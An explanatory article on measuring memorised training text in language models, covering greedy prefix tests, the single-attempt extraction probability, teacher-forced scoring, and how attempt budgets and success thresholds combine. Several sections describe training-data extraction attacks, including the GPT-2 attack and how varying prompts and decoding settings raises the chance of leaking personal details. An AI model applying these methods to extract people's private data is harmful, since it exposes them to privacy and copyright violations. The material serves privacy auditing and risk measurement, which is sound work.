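# Discoverable memorisation in language models: attempt budgets, success probabilities and how they are estimated

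## The yes-or-no test for memorised training text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers make one by training a neural network on a very large collection of documents, called the training data. Training adjusts the network to give more probability to the text that actually came next. Most of what the network learns is general, such as grammar or the conventions of a news report, but some is specific to single documents. When prompted with the opening of certain training passages, a model will continue them word for word, sometimes at length. Researchers call this memorisation, and their most common test for it has a yes-or-no result. They prompt the model with the start of a training passage, let it generate once, and check whether the output exactly matches the rest of the passage.

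These results matter outside research mostly because of privacy and copyright. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to print one person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. The details were already public as contact information for a software project, but a model can repeat them to anybody in any setting, and a model trained on private messages could leak unpublished information. On copyright, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, distinguish whether a generated passage infringes from whether the model itself counts as a copy of a work it has memorised, in which case a US court could order the model's destruction. Plaintiffs often cite memorisation research in copyright suits, so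 the definition of memorisation behind a published number can matter a good deal.

### From probabilities to text

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that fifty tokens come to about 127 characters, or 25 English words, in the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of openly available models. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding scheme then picks one token, and the program adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the text before it.

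Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and only three tokens can come next: "mat" with probability 0.5, "sofa" with 0.3 and "roof" with 0.2. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it writes "mat" every time. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities. Users can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, written T. The program divides every logit by T before converting the logits to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Lowering T brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, while raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

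Two other schemes discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold.

| Decoding scheme | "mat" | "sofa" | "roof" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random sampling, T = 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
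| Random sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 |
| Random sampling, T = 2 | 0.415 | 0.322 | 0.263 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Nucleus, share 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |

The last two rows agree only because of the probabilities in this example. If "mat" had probability 0.95, nucleus sampling with a share of 0.7 would keep only "mat", while top-k with k = 2 would still keep two tokens.

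Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same prompt, so repeating a prompt adds no information about memorisation. Under the other decoding schemes, a second attempt may succeed where the first failed.

### The one-attempt definition

Take a passage z from the training data and cut it in two, so that z = x ‖ s. Here x is the prefix, a tokens long, s is the target suffix, j tokens long, and ‖ means "followed by". Let G(x) stand for the j tokens that the model generates from x under the chosen decoding scheme. The passage is discoverably extractable if

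G(x) = s.

Apart from the notation, this definition is the one given in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), which draws on earlier papers. With greedy decoding, a given model and passage always produce the same outcome, either a success or a failure. The extraction rate is the share of successes when the test is run over many passages.

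The match must be exact, so a model that gets 49 of 50 tokens right but writes a semicolon for a comma fails. The test also compares the output with only one suffix. If the same prefix occurs in several training documents that continue differently, a model may reproduce one of the other documents perfectly and still fail. Carlini and colleagues measured this effect in their 2022 study. For passages that occurred about 100 times in the training data, 15.8% of outputs matched the expected suffix, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the training data when joined to their prompts. They kept the narrower test because searching the whole collection for every output takes too much computation.

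### How the test came about

A model could minimise its training error by memorising which token follows every prefix in the training data. Before 2020, many people assumed that large models memorised little, because they associated memorisation with overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new text. Large models hardly overfitted. GPT-2's error, for example, was only about 10% lower on its training data than on unseen text.

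The GPT-2 attack disproved that assumption. Carlini and colleagues generated 200,000 texts with each of three methods, one of which prompted the model with short snippets from the web. They ranked the texts by six measures meant to pick out suspiciously probable ones, and chose 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations of method and measure. They then searched the web and had GPT-2's makers check the original data, and found that 604 of the 1,800 candidates contained memorised training text. This text included news stories, software licences, error logs and contact details.

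Their paper also contains an early formal definition, which is looser than the one above. It counts a string as extractable if *some* prefix makes it the model's most likely continuation. This is too broad, since a model told to repeat a sentence will usually repeat it, memorised or not. The team saw the problem but found no simple way to reword the definition, so in practice they avoided the problem by using only short prompts.

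A more serious weakness of the attack was that it showed at least 604 memorised texts existed but couldn't be used to estimate how many it had missed. Prompting with the training data itself avoids this problem because the tester already knows the right answer. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first of these prefix tests in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, a paper about removing repeated text from training collections. They gave models the first 32 tokens of a document, drew the continuation by top-k sampling with k = 50, and accepted near-matches. When the document had near-duplicates in the training data, a model trained on the uncleaned collection reproduced the true continuation more than 40% of the time. The strict version of the test, which uses greedy decoding, came later.

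The yes-or-no test dates from the 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues. They called a string s extractable with k tokens of context if s follows some k-token prefix in the training data and the model, prompted with that prefix, produces s under greedy decoding. In their example, a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

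Testing all 800 gigabytes of GPT-Neo's training data would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor, so the researchers tested samples. The main sample had roughly 500,000 passages, each 50 to 500 tokens long, and deliberately over-represented text that occurs many times. Extraction rose with model size, the number of repetitions and the length of the prefix. The researchers also ran the same prompts through GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection. It completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's successes were not just good guesses at predictable text. The 40% is not an estimate for the average training passage, because the sample favoured repeated text. From a second, uniform sample, the researchers estimated that the largest model they tested, with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1%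 of its training data.

The team compared greedy decoding with beam search, which extends many partial continuations in parallel and returns the most probable one it finds. With 100 in parallel, beam search extracted slightly more memorised text, just under 2 percentage points more on average and 5.6 at most. They ran no experiment with random sampling. Earlier work had found that it makes a model's output more novel, and they wanted to discover as much memorised text as possible, which they called "an antithetical goal to maximizing linguistic novelty". This reasoning applies to a single output per prompt, not to someone who sends the same prompt a hundred times, and Hayes and colleagues later showed that greedy decoding misses passages that sampling finds.

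The greedy test nevertheless became the standard, including in the reports developers publish with new models. In March 2026, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues still described it as the most common way to assess memorisation, in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*.

### Why fifty tokens

*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, a survey by Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), reports that most researchers use a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of 50. The suffix length traces back to Lee and colleagues, who were looking for duplicated text and had to decide how long a shared string must be before coincidence becomes implausible. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were very common. They inspected 25-token matches by hand, found no false ones, and doubled the length to be safe. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) also reached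 50 by doubling 25 in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They checked news articles written after a large training collection was complete for overlaps with it and found none longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations.

Later evidence supports the caution that some passages pass the test because their text is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the greedy test on Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, while the estimated rate for comparable passages written after its training was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation would therefore be expected from predictable text alone. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

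None of this justifies a *prefix* of 50 tokens, which is a matter of convention and cost. It is not a harmless one. In the 2022 study the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the sampled suffixes after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token one. A rate measured with short prefixes leaves out text that the model would have produced with more to go on, and two rates measured with different prefix lengths are not comparable. (Some later papers, that of Hayes and colleagues among them, give the range of prefixes in the 2022 study as 50 to 500 tokens. The passages ran to 500, but the last 50 tokens of each were the target, so in the main test the prefixes stopped at 450.)

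The best-known variant prompts the model with 32 tokens and checks whether it reproduces the next 32. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) applied it to Pythia, a family of open models built for research, using only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token training sequence to limit computation. The study also recorded a memorisation score, the share of the 32 suffix tokens that the greedy output gets right. A full score is the same as passing. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applied the same 32-token test throughout the training of Pythia models and found that they got much of a passage right, token by token, before they passed.

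### Memorised, discoverable, extractable

Here, a model has memorised a training text if its parameters hold information about that text, whether or not anyone ever gets the text out. Cooper and colleagues, writing about books, describe extraction as reconstructing training text in the model's output, and memorisation as covering reconstruction by any examination of the model. A long and distinctive extracted passage is therefore evidence of memorisation, but a failed extraction is not evidence against it, because a different prompt or decoding scheme might have succeeded.

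In discoverable extraction, the tester holds the training data and prompts the model with the true prefix, which an outsider usually cannot do. Nasr and colleagues introduced the term *extractably memorised* for training text that an adversary without access to the training set can get the model to produce by constructing a prompt. In their terms, the yes-or-no test measures discoverable memorisation.

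Terminology varies across the literature. The 2022 study and the Pythia work both used "extractable" for what is now called discoverable extraction, so Satvaty and colleagues rename the Pythia measure "k-discoverable". In July 2026, Cooper and colleagues proposed another meaning for "extractable memorization", which adds a test against non-training text and a realistic limit on attempts.

Researchers often treat the discoverable rate as an upper bound on what an adversary could extract, because nobody should do better than a tester who already has the true prefix. Nasr and colleagues tested this on the 6-billion-parameter model. For 16,647 training passages, they compared the known results of the greedy prefix test with those of an attack that prompted the model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens.

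| | Discoverable | Not discoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted by the attack | 1,799 | 618 |
| Not extracted | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The attack recovered a little over a third of the discoverable passages, which is a lot for an adversary who knows nothing about the training set. But it also recovered 618 passages that the prefix test had marked as failures, so the test does not give the supposed upper bound on what an attack can recover. The true prefix should be the better prompt for those passages too. Nasr and colleagues suspected that the test missed them because it used greedy decoding, which produces only one output per prefix.

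## The probability of extraction in a single attempt

The single-attempt probability, written p_z, measures how often a model reproduces a passage when its output is sampled. It is the probability that one sampled continuation of the prefix matches the target suffix exactly. If p_z is 0.5, about half of all attempts will reproduce the suffix, and if it is 0.001, about one in a thousand will.

Hayes and colleagues built their measure of memorisation on this number. Write the j tokens of the target suffix as s₁, s₂, …, sⱼ, and let q stand for the next-token probabilities after the decoding scheme has adjusted them. Then

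p_z = q(s₁ | x) × q(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × q(sⱼ | x, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one target token, given the prefix x and all the target tokens before it. Tiwari and Suh (2024) published the same formula shortly afterwards in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, where they called it the Exact Sample Probability. Cooper and colleagues call it the generation probability in their July 2026 paper, and use the term "extraction probability" only when the value is too high to be explained by the text being predictable.

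### A sense of scale

p_z is the product of the probabilities of each token in the suffix, so it is usually very small for a 50-token suffix. A value that would be negligible in most settings can therefore be high here. If a model chose evenly among 40 tokens at every step, any particular 50-token continuation would have a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰. If each target token has a probability of 0.9, p_z is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A suffix of 100 such tokens has a p_z of about 0.000027, so values for suffixes of different lengths are not directly comparable.

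In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p_z is at least 0.001. For a 50-token sequence to reach that value, the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the 50th root of their product) must be about 0.87, and for a p_z of 0.5 it must be nearly 0.99. So even the lower value requires the model to assign a fairly high probability to almost every token of the true text.

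Passages with the same p_z can have very different token probabilities. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.87 each give a p_z of about 0.001, as do 49 tokens with a probability of 1 and one with a probability of 0.001. Tiwari and Suh averaged the token probabilities at each position in the suffix, using Meta's Llama and OPT models. In 50-token suffixes, the last token was about 1.1 times as probable as the first. In four-token names of people, places and organisations, the last token was 5 to 10 times as probable as the first. Tiwari and Suh suggest that models memorise unusual strings more strongly. A simpler explanation is that the first tokens of a name leave few plausible ways to finish it.

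### Scoring a passage without generating it

For exact matches, a tester can calculate p_z without sampling many continuations and counting the matches, because the tester already has the true passage and can look up the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. Researchers call this teacher-forced scoring. At every position, the model receives the true preceding text, regardless of what it would have written itself.

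1. Run the model once over the whole passage, prefix and suffix together. At each position it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, using only the text up to that point.
2. Take the logits at the positions that predict the suffix and apply the decoding scheme, for instance by dividing them by the temperature and discarding all but the top k. Convert the rest into probabilities.
3. At each position, read off the probability of the token that comes next in the true passage.
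4. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The exponential of the sum is p_z.

Adding the logarithms of the token probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but avoids numbers too small for a computer to store. If fifty tokens each have a probability of 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁵⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sum of the natural logarithms is about −115, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

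Suppose the passage is "The cat sat on the mat and slept", the prefix ends at the second "the", and the decoding scheme is top-k with k = 2. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Target token | Probability from the model | Total for the top two tokens | Probability under top-k | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mat" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | −0.470 |
| "and" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.667 | −0.405 |
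| "slept" | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | −0.916 |

The logarithms add up to about −1.792, so p_z is 0.167.

Hayes and colleagues point out that the same pass can also be used for other prefix and suffix lengths. Dropping the first row and adding the other two logarithms ends the prefix at "mat" and gives 0.267 for "and slept". Dropping the last row instead tests only "mat and" and gives 0.417. The greedy test requires generating a new continuation for each new prefix.

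Every probability in the table depends on all the preceding text, starting from the first "The", so one pass lets the tester change where the prompt ends but not where it begins. Finding the probability of "and slept" after the shorter prompt "on the mat" takes a second pass.

Other sampling settings need no further pass if the tester has kept the logits. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling all operate on the logits, so the tester can repeat steps 2 to 4 for each setting. Random sampling at T = 1, for example, uses the second column of the table directly and gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09. The same pass also gives the greedy result, since greedy decoding reproduces the suffix if and only if every target token ranks first at its position. Here greedy decoding fails because "slept" ranks second.

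The original code of Hayes and colleagues fed in the passage one token at a time. Cooper and colleagues observed that a single pass gives the same probabilities and takes less time than generating a greedy continuation, because the model can process known tokens in parallel but has to generate new ones in order. Using four GPUs, they scored 10,000 passages of 100 tokens each on Pythia 2.8B in under four minutes.

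The method can also compute probabilities too small to detect with any feasible amount of sampling. Cooper and colleagues worked with scores as small as 10⁻²⁷ for passages from books, though they kept only the order of magnitude because the leading digits were unreliable at that size. The method requires access to the logits, so it cannot be used with a service that returns only text.

The formula assumes that a model generates text from left to right. Diffusion language models instead fill in a passage over a series of sampling steps. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts p_z to them by multiplying together the probabilities of the correct tokens, each taken at the step where the model recovers that token.

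### How greedy decoding errs in both directions

Greedy decoding is a special case of the formula in which every factor is 1 or 0, so p_z is also 1 or 0. This value is correct for greedy decoding, but it can badly overestimate or underestimate the probability of extraction by sampling.

Greedy decoding can miss text that sampling has a reasonable chance of producing. Hayes and colleagues prompted Pythia 12B with the first 50 tokens of a training passage, and the greedy output matched the next 36. The true 87th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the rest of its output drifted away from the passage. If it had chosen the true token there, it would have completed the suffix, because all the remaining target tokens ranked first. Top-k sampling, with k = 40 and T = 1, produces the whole suffix with probability 16.2%, or about once in six attempts.

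A second-ranked token cannot have a probability above 0.5, so the other 49 tokens must have had a joint probability of at least 0.32, or about 0.98 each on average. The greedy test still counts this passage as a failure.

The greedy continuation was also the less probable of the two overall. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token without regard to what follows, and there may be no highly probable token after it. A token with probability 0.6 followed by one with probability 0.3 gives a sequence probability of 0.18, while 0.4 followed by 0.9 gives 0.36.

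Hayes and colleagues give four more examples, all from Wikipedia, with p_z between 7.5% and 14.9%. In one, the greedy output lists the Japanese handball player Yoshihiro Nikawadori as competing in the 1984 Olympics instead of the 1988 Games, then repeats the wrong year in the list of categories. In another, it places a Polish village south-west of Sierakowice instead of east of it. Much of the text in these examples is boilerplate that recurs across many articles, so familiarity with the format may contribute to p_z, along with memory of the particular page.

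The true continuation is sometimes only slightly less probable than the one greedy decoding produces. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 1 13B gave the greedy continuation a probability of 14.8% and the true one 14.3%.

Greedy decoding can also count a text as extracted when sampling would rarely produce it. If each of a suffix's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, every token ranks first and greedy decoding always reproduces the suffix, but sampling produces it only about once in 200 attempts. A token can rank first with a probability far below 0.9, so p_z can be much lower still when greedy decoding succeeds.

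Greedy decoding never misses a passage that sampling would produce more often than not. If p_z is above 0.5, every target token must have a probability above 0.5, so each one ranks first and greedy decoding selects it.

This makes both errors visible in results from Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), whose paper *PrivacyGuard* describes a set of privacy-testing tools from Meta. They tested Pythia 12B on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which are part of Pythia's training data.

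| Decoding scheme and criterion | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Greedy, exact match | 4.5% |
| Top-k (k = 40), p_z above 0.5 | 1.4% |
| Top-k (k = 40), p_z above 0.01 | 6.8% |

The 1.4% of passages that sampling would reproduce in more than half of attempts must all be greedy successes. Greedy decoding also reproduced another 3.1% of passages, more than two-thirds of its successes, that sampling would reproduce in at most half of attempts. At least 2.3% of passages failed the greedy test even though sampling would reproduce them in more than 1% of attempts.

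### The same suffix after a different prefix

The value of p_z depends on the prefix, the decoding scheme and, most obviously, the model. For a famous line in *The Great Gatsby* about "careless people", Cooper and colleagues measured a p_z of 35.2% with Llama 1 30B and lower values with the other Llama 1 models.

Longer prefixes raise extraction rates on average, as Carlini and colleagues found in 2022, but Tiwari and Suh showed that this does not hold for every passage. They lengthened the prefix from 10 to 50 tokens in steps of 10 and measured p_z for each passage at each length. Between 4% and 5% of the 50-token suffixes, and roughly 18% of the four-token names, were less probable after the longest prefix than after the shortest. About a third of the 50-token suffixes were most probable after a prefix of intermediate length. These figures do not show how large the changes were, so some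 of the reversals may be between probabilities too small to matter in practice.

Any other text in the prompt also counts as part of the prefix. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) studies the effect of this text by comparing the log-probability of a suffix after its prefix alone with its log-probability when context is added.

Adding a special token to the start of the text can change extraction results slightly, even though the token carries no information about the passage. Many models are designed for text that begins with such a token, but Pythia's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) does not add one by default, and Hayes and colleagues ran their tests without it. Cooper and colleagues first reproduced those results exactly, then repeated the test with the token added. On Pythia 1B, the share of Enron passages with a p_z above zero rose from 5.27% to 5.52%, while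 the greedy extraction rate fell from 0.76% to 0.74%.

### Sampling settings

Under random sampling, every token has a nonzero probability, so p_z is never exactly zero. Under top-k sampling, p_z is zero if any target token falls outside the top k, however probable the other 49 are. When Hayes and colleagues scored 10,000 Enron passages on Pythia 2.8B with k = 40, about 9,000 had a p_z of exactly zero. Slightly fewer did under nucleus sampling with a share of 0.9.

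Such a zero means that this decoding scheme can never produce the suffix from this prefix. The model may still give the suffix some probability, and may have memorised some of the passage. Tiwari and Suh found an example in the training text, a web page that misspelled the name of Mariano Rajoy, the former Spanish prime minister, as "Mariano Rahoy". Under top-k sampling, the misspelling had a probability of zero and the correct spelling had a probability of 0.97.

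Raising k admits tokens that the scheme previously excluded, but lowers the probability of those already admitted. For example, after "The cat sat on the", the probability of "sofa" rises from 0 with k = 1 to 0.375 with k = 2, then falls to 0.3 with k = 3.

A whole passage follows the same pattern. Its p_z stays at zero until k reaches the rank of the lowest-ranked target token, then jumps to its highest value and declines as k grows further. In the Pythia 12B example, every target token ranked first or second, so p_z would be higher with k = 2 than the 16.2% measured with k = 40. Nucleus sampling behaves the same way as its threshold rises.

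Temperature excludes no tokens, but it too can raise or lower p_z. A small increase in T raises a token's probability if its logit is below the probability-weighted average logit at that position, and lowers it if its logit is above that average. The top-ranked token therefore becomes less probable whenever any other token has a lower logit, and tokens far down the ranking become more probable.

In two invented suffixes of 50 tokens, each target token has only one alternative. In the first suffix, every target token has a probability of 0.9 at T = 1. In the second, 49 target tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.3, so the alternative to that token ranks first.

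| Decoding scheme | p_z with all 50 tokens at 0.9 | p_z with 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |
| Random sampling, T = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Random sampling, T = 1 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Random sampling, T = 2 | 0.0000006 | 0.004 |

At T = 1 the second suffix is about 36 times as probable as the first, even though greedy decoding misses it. At T = 0.5 the first suffix is more probable. Raising T from 0.5 to 1 increases p_z for the second suffix because its weak token gains more, proportionally, than the other 49 tokens lose together. At T = 2 the small losses on those 49 tokens outweigh the weak token's gain.

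Hayes and colleagues compared settings of all three kinds on Pythia 2.8B, again with 10,000 Enron passages. With k = 2, about 1.5% of passages had a p_z of at least 0.1, slightly more than the 1.3% that greedy decoding reproduced. With k = 40 or k = 80, the share was below the greedy rate. When the researchers allowed more attempts per passage, which amounts to accepting a lower p_z, they extracted more passages with the larger values of k than with k = 2 or greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling and temperature showed similar trends.

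The values of k have no strict ordering because each favours different passages. A small k concentrates probability on passages whose tokens all rank near the top and gives every other passage zero probability. A large k makes many more passages possible to extract but lowers the probability of the first group. Which value yields the higher count depends on the p_z the tester requires. At a required p_z of 0.9, no value of k can extract more passages than greedy decoding, since greedy decoding already extracts any passage with a p_z above 0.5. In the experiment, every k above 1 started below the greedy rate at that level.

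A user may well choose different settings from the tester. Hayes and colleagues argue that a published rate is still useful because the trends are regular, and that anyone concerned about the difference can recompute the rate for other settings with little computation. This is reasonable for an average over thousands of passages, but less reassuring for a single passage, such as a person's phone number, where raising k from 40 to 41 can make an impossible output possible.

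## Attempt budgets and success thresholds

Most people who use a model can try more than once. A suffix with a single-attempt probability, p_z, of 0.001 will probably not appear in ten attempts but will almost certainly appear in 10,000. Hayes and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the definition of extraction. The attempt budget, n, is how many continuations someone may sample from the same prefix. The success threshold, p, is the minimum probability of at least one exact match in those n samples for the suffix to count as extractable.

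Let G₁(x), …, Gₙ(x) be n independent continuations of the prefix x, all from the same model and decoding scheme. The passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if

Pr(Gᵢ(x) = s for at least one i) ≥ p.

With n = 1, p = 1 and greedy decoding, this is the same as the yes-or-no test. The tester chooses p and calculates p_z from the model and the passage.

### From one attempt to many

One attempt fails with probability 1 − p_z. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ. The passage meets the definition when this is at least p, or equivalently when

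(1 − p_z)ⁿ ≤ 1 − p.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × log(1 − p_z) ≤ log(1 − p). Since log(1 − p_z) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

The smallest sufficient budget is the right-hand side rounded up to a whole number. If p_z is 0, no budget is enough, and if it is 1, one attempt is enough. For values in between, the probability of success gets closer to 1 with each additional attempt but never reaches it.

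For the Pythia 12B suffix with a p_z of 0.162, the formula gives these budgets:

| Success threshold p | Value of the formula | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.92 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 13.03 | 14 |
| 0.999 | 39.08 | 40 |

Thirteen attempts would succeed with probability 0.8995, just short of 0.9.

Hayes and colleagues also say that a user would need about six attempts "in expectation". This is the mean number of attempts until the first success, 1/p_z, which is about 6.2 here. More than half of users who kept sampling until they succeeded would finish by the fourth attempt, but a few long runs of failures raise the mean, and about 3% would still be trying after 20. The probability of succeeding within six attempts is 0.65, so the mean is a poor guide to how many attempts make success likely.

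When p_z is small, the required budget is close to −ln(1 − p) / p_z, a fixed multiple of the mean wait for a given p. The multiple is about 0.7 for p = 0.5, 2.3 for p = 0.9 and 6.9 for p = 0.999. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.999 therefore takes about ten times as many attempts, whatever the passage. A budget equal to the mean wait succeeds about 63% of the time.

The derivation holds for any method of generating text, as long as every attempt is independent and has the same probability of success. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* therefore uses the same formula for diffusion models and changes only how p_z is calculated.

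### Two numbers, one cut-off

Solving the same inequality for p_z gives

p_z ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n).

Call the right-hand side τ, the probability cut-off. Once the tester has chosen n and p, the test compares every passage's p_z with this one number. Any two pairs with the same τ pick out the same passages, on every model and every dataset. A cut-off of 0.001, for example, corresponds to all of these pairs, apart from rounding:

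| Success threshold p | Attempt budget n |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 693 |
| 0.95 | 2,995 |

Requiring a 10% chance of extraction within 106 attempts selects the same passages as requiring a 95% chance within 2,995, although the first standard sounds much weaker.

Results for different values of n and p can therefore look like separate findings when they are the same one. Hayes and colleagues report that on Pythia 2.8B, with passages from the Enron emails, the extraction rate approaches the greedy rate of 1.3% only when n exceeds 17 for p = 0.5, or 169 for p = 0.999. In both cases a passage needs a p_z of at least about 0.04 to count, so both results mean that roughly 1.3% of the passages reach that value. Their graphs show the extraction rate against n, with a separate curve for each p. On a logarithmic n axis, these are nearly the same curve shifted sideways, with the curve for p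 = 0.9 to the right of the curve for p = 0.1 by a factor of about 22.

As n grows, τ falls towards zero, and the extraction rate approaches the share of passages that have any chance of being generated. For Pythia 2.8B on the Enron passages, with top-k sampling and k = 40, that share is 9.04%, nearly seven times the greedy rate. Hayes and colleagues call it the worst case for this model and decoding scheme. The worst case depends heavily on the scheme. Under random sampling, p_z is never zero, so the worst case is 100% regardless of what the model has memorised.

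For books, Cooper and colleagues set τ directly at 0.001, without specifying n or p. They interpret this as needing about 1,000 prompts on average to get one success, though a run of exactly 1,000 prompts would still fail about 37% of the time.

### Why state two numbers?

A cut-off of 0.00001 means little to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but the developer may know how many requests a customer can send and how much risk of a leak is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues suggest setting the number of attempts, n, from the computing budget of a likely attacker. The developer can then check that sensitive passages would take more than n attempts to extract, and can enforce that limit by restricting how often users query the model. Melis and colleagues likewise propose tying n to query limits or computing budgets.

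Suppose a service allows each user 1,000 attempts at a passage, and the developer will accept a 1% chance that a user extracts it. Then τ is 1 − 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.00001, and any passage with a higher p_z needs attention. Reducing the limit to 100 attempts raises τ to about 0.0001.

In this use, a low p is the cautious choice. With n = 39 and p = 0.999, the passage with a p_z of 0.162 does not count as extractable, even though a user would have a just under 99.9% chance of obtaining it in 39 attempts. Hayes and colleagues recommend low values of p when even a small chance of a leak would be a problem, as with personal information.

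It also matters whether n counts one user's attempts or all users' attempts. In *ProPILE*, which introduces a tool for checking whether a model reveals someone's personal details, Kim, Yun and colleagues consider a hypothetical service with 100 million users. If 0.01% of them each try ten times to obtain a detail that has a single-attempt probability of 0.01%, they make 100,000 attempts and should succeed about ten times. (The paper's main text gives 100, but the calculation in its footnote correctly gives 10.) Each of these users has only a 0.1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%. A limit on each user's attempts therefore protects much better against a single attacker than against the detail leaking to at least one user.

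The extraction rate for a given attempt budget n and success threshold p doesn't predict how much text a user would obtain. If every passage in a set has a 40% chance of appearing within the budget, the rate at p = 0.5 is zero, but a user who tries them all should extract about 40% of the set. This expected share is the average of 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ over the passages, where p_z is the chance of generating passage z in one attempt, and it needs no success threshold. Hayes and colleagues say they designed the measure to make the expected rate match the amount of memorised text that users receive. The average fits that aim better than the share of passages above a threshold.

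### What the formula assumes about attempts

A tester who runs the model privately can make every attempt independent by using the same prompt with fresh random numbers. Attempts through a public service may not be independent. If the service stores its first reply to a prompt and returns that reply each time, a hundred attempts give no more information than one. If earlier replies stay in the conversation, every new attempt has a different prompt and so a different p_z.

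Independent sampling is also wasteful because it can repeat the same wrong continuation. An attacker who could try continuations in order, starting with the most probable, would never repeat one. The probabilities of all continuations sum to 1, so at most 1/p_z of them can be at least as probable as the target. With a p_z of 0.162, this attacker would therefore reach the target suffix within six guesses, while one who samples needs 40 attempts for a 99.9% chance.

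Ranking every possible 50-token continuation by probability is not feasible, but search methods can find some of the most probable ones. In their March 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search to compute a lower bound on the probability of near-verbatim extraction, with about as much computation as 20 samples. They also note in the study of books that they could often extract a near-verbatim copy of a suffix with a p_z around 0.001 in one deterministic attempt. The attempt budget thus measures the effort of repeated sampling, which can be far more than the minimum an attacker needs.

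The formula also assumes that every attempt uses the same prompt. If the prompts vary, with success probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one success becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose one prompt yields a phone number with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.05. A hundred attempts with the weaker prompt have about a 10% chance of producing the number at least once, while fifty attempts with each prompt have about a 93% chance, so an attacker who doesn't know which prompt is better gains a lot by trying both. *PII-Scope* (2024), which compares attacks that extract personal information, reports that combining prompts and adapting them between queries increased the extraction rate for email addresses up to fivefold on modest budgets. The gain should usually be smaller for a tester who already has the true prefix.

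Attackers can also vary the decoding scheme. On Pythia 2.8B, Hayes and colleagues measured an extraction rate close to zero with a high p and fewer than ten attempts, compared with 1.3% for greedy decoding. They suggest that the greedy rates developers report may therefore overstate what end users encounter. This is plausible for users who can only sample, but anyone who can set the temperature to zero gets the greedy output in one attempt and can use the remaining attempts for sampling.

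Producing the right text is of limited use to an attacker who cannot recognise it. Hayes and colleagues argue that a success after several attempts can be as damaging as an immediate one, because an attacker can check many kinds of sensitive information elsewhere. An attacker can test whether a card number works, for example, but may have no way to check a sentence from a private medical letter, and could be left with dozens of plausible versions. Hayes and colleagues compare the n outputs to an anonymity set, a group of candidates among which the true text may be hard to pick out.

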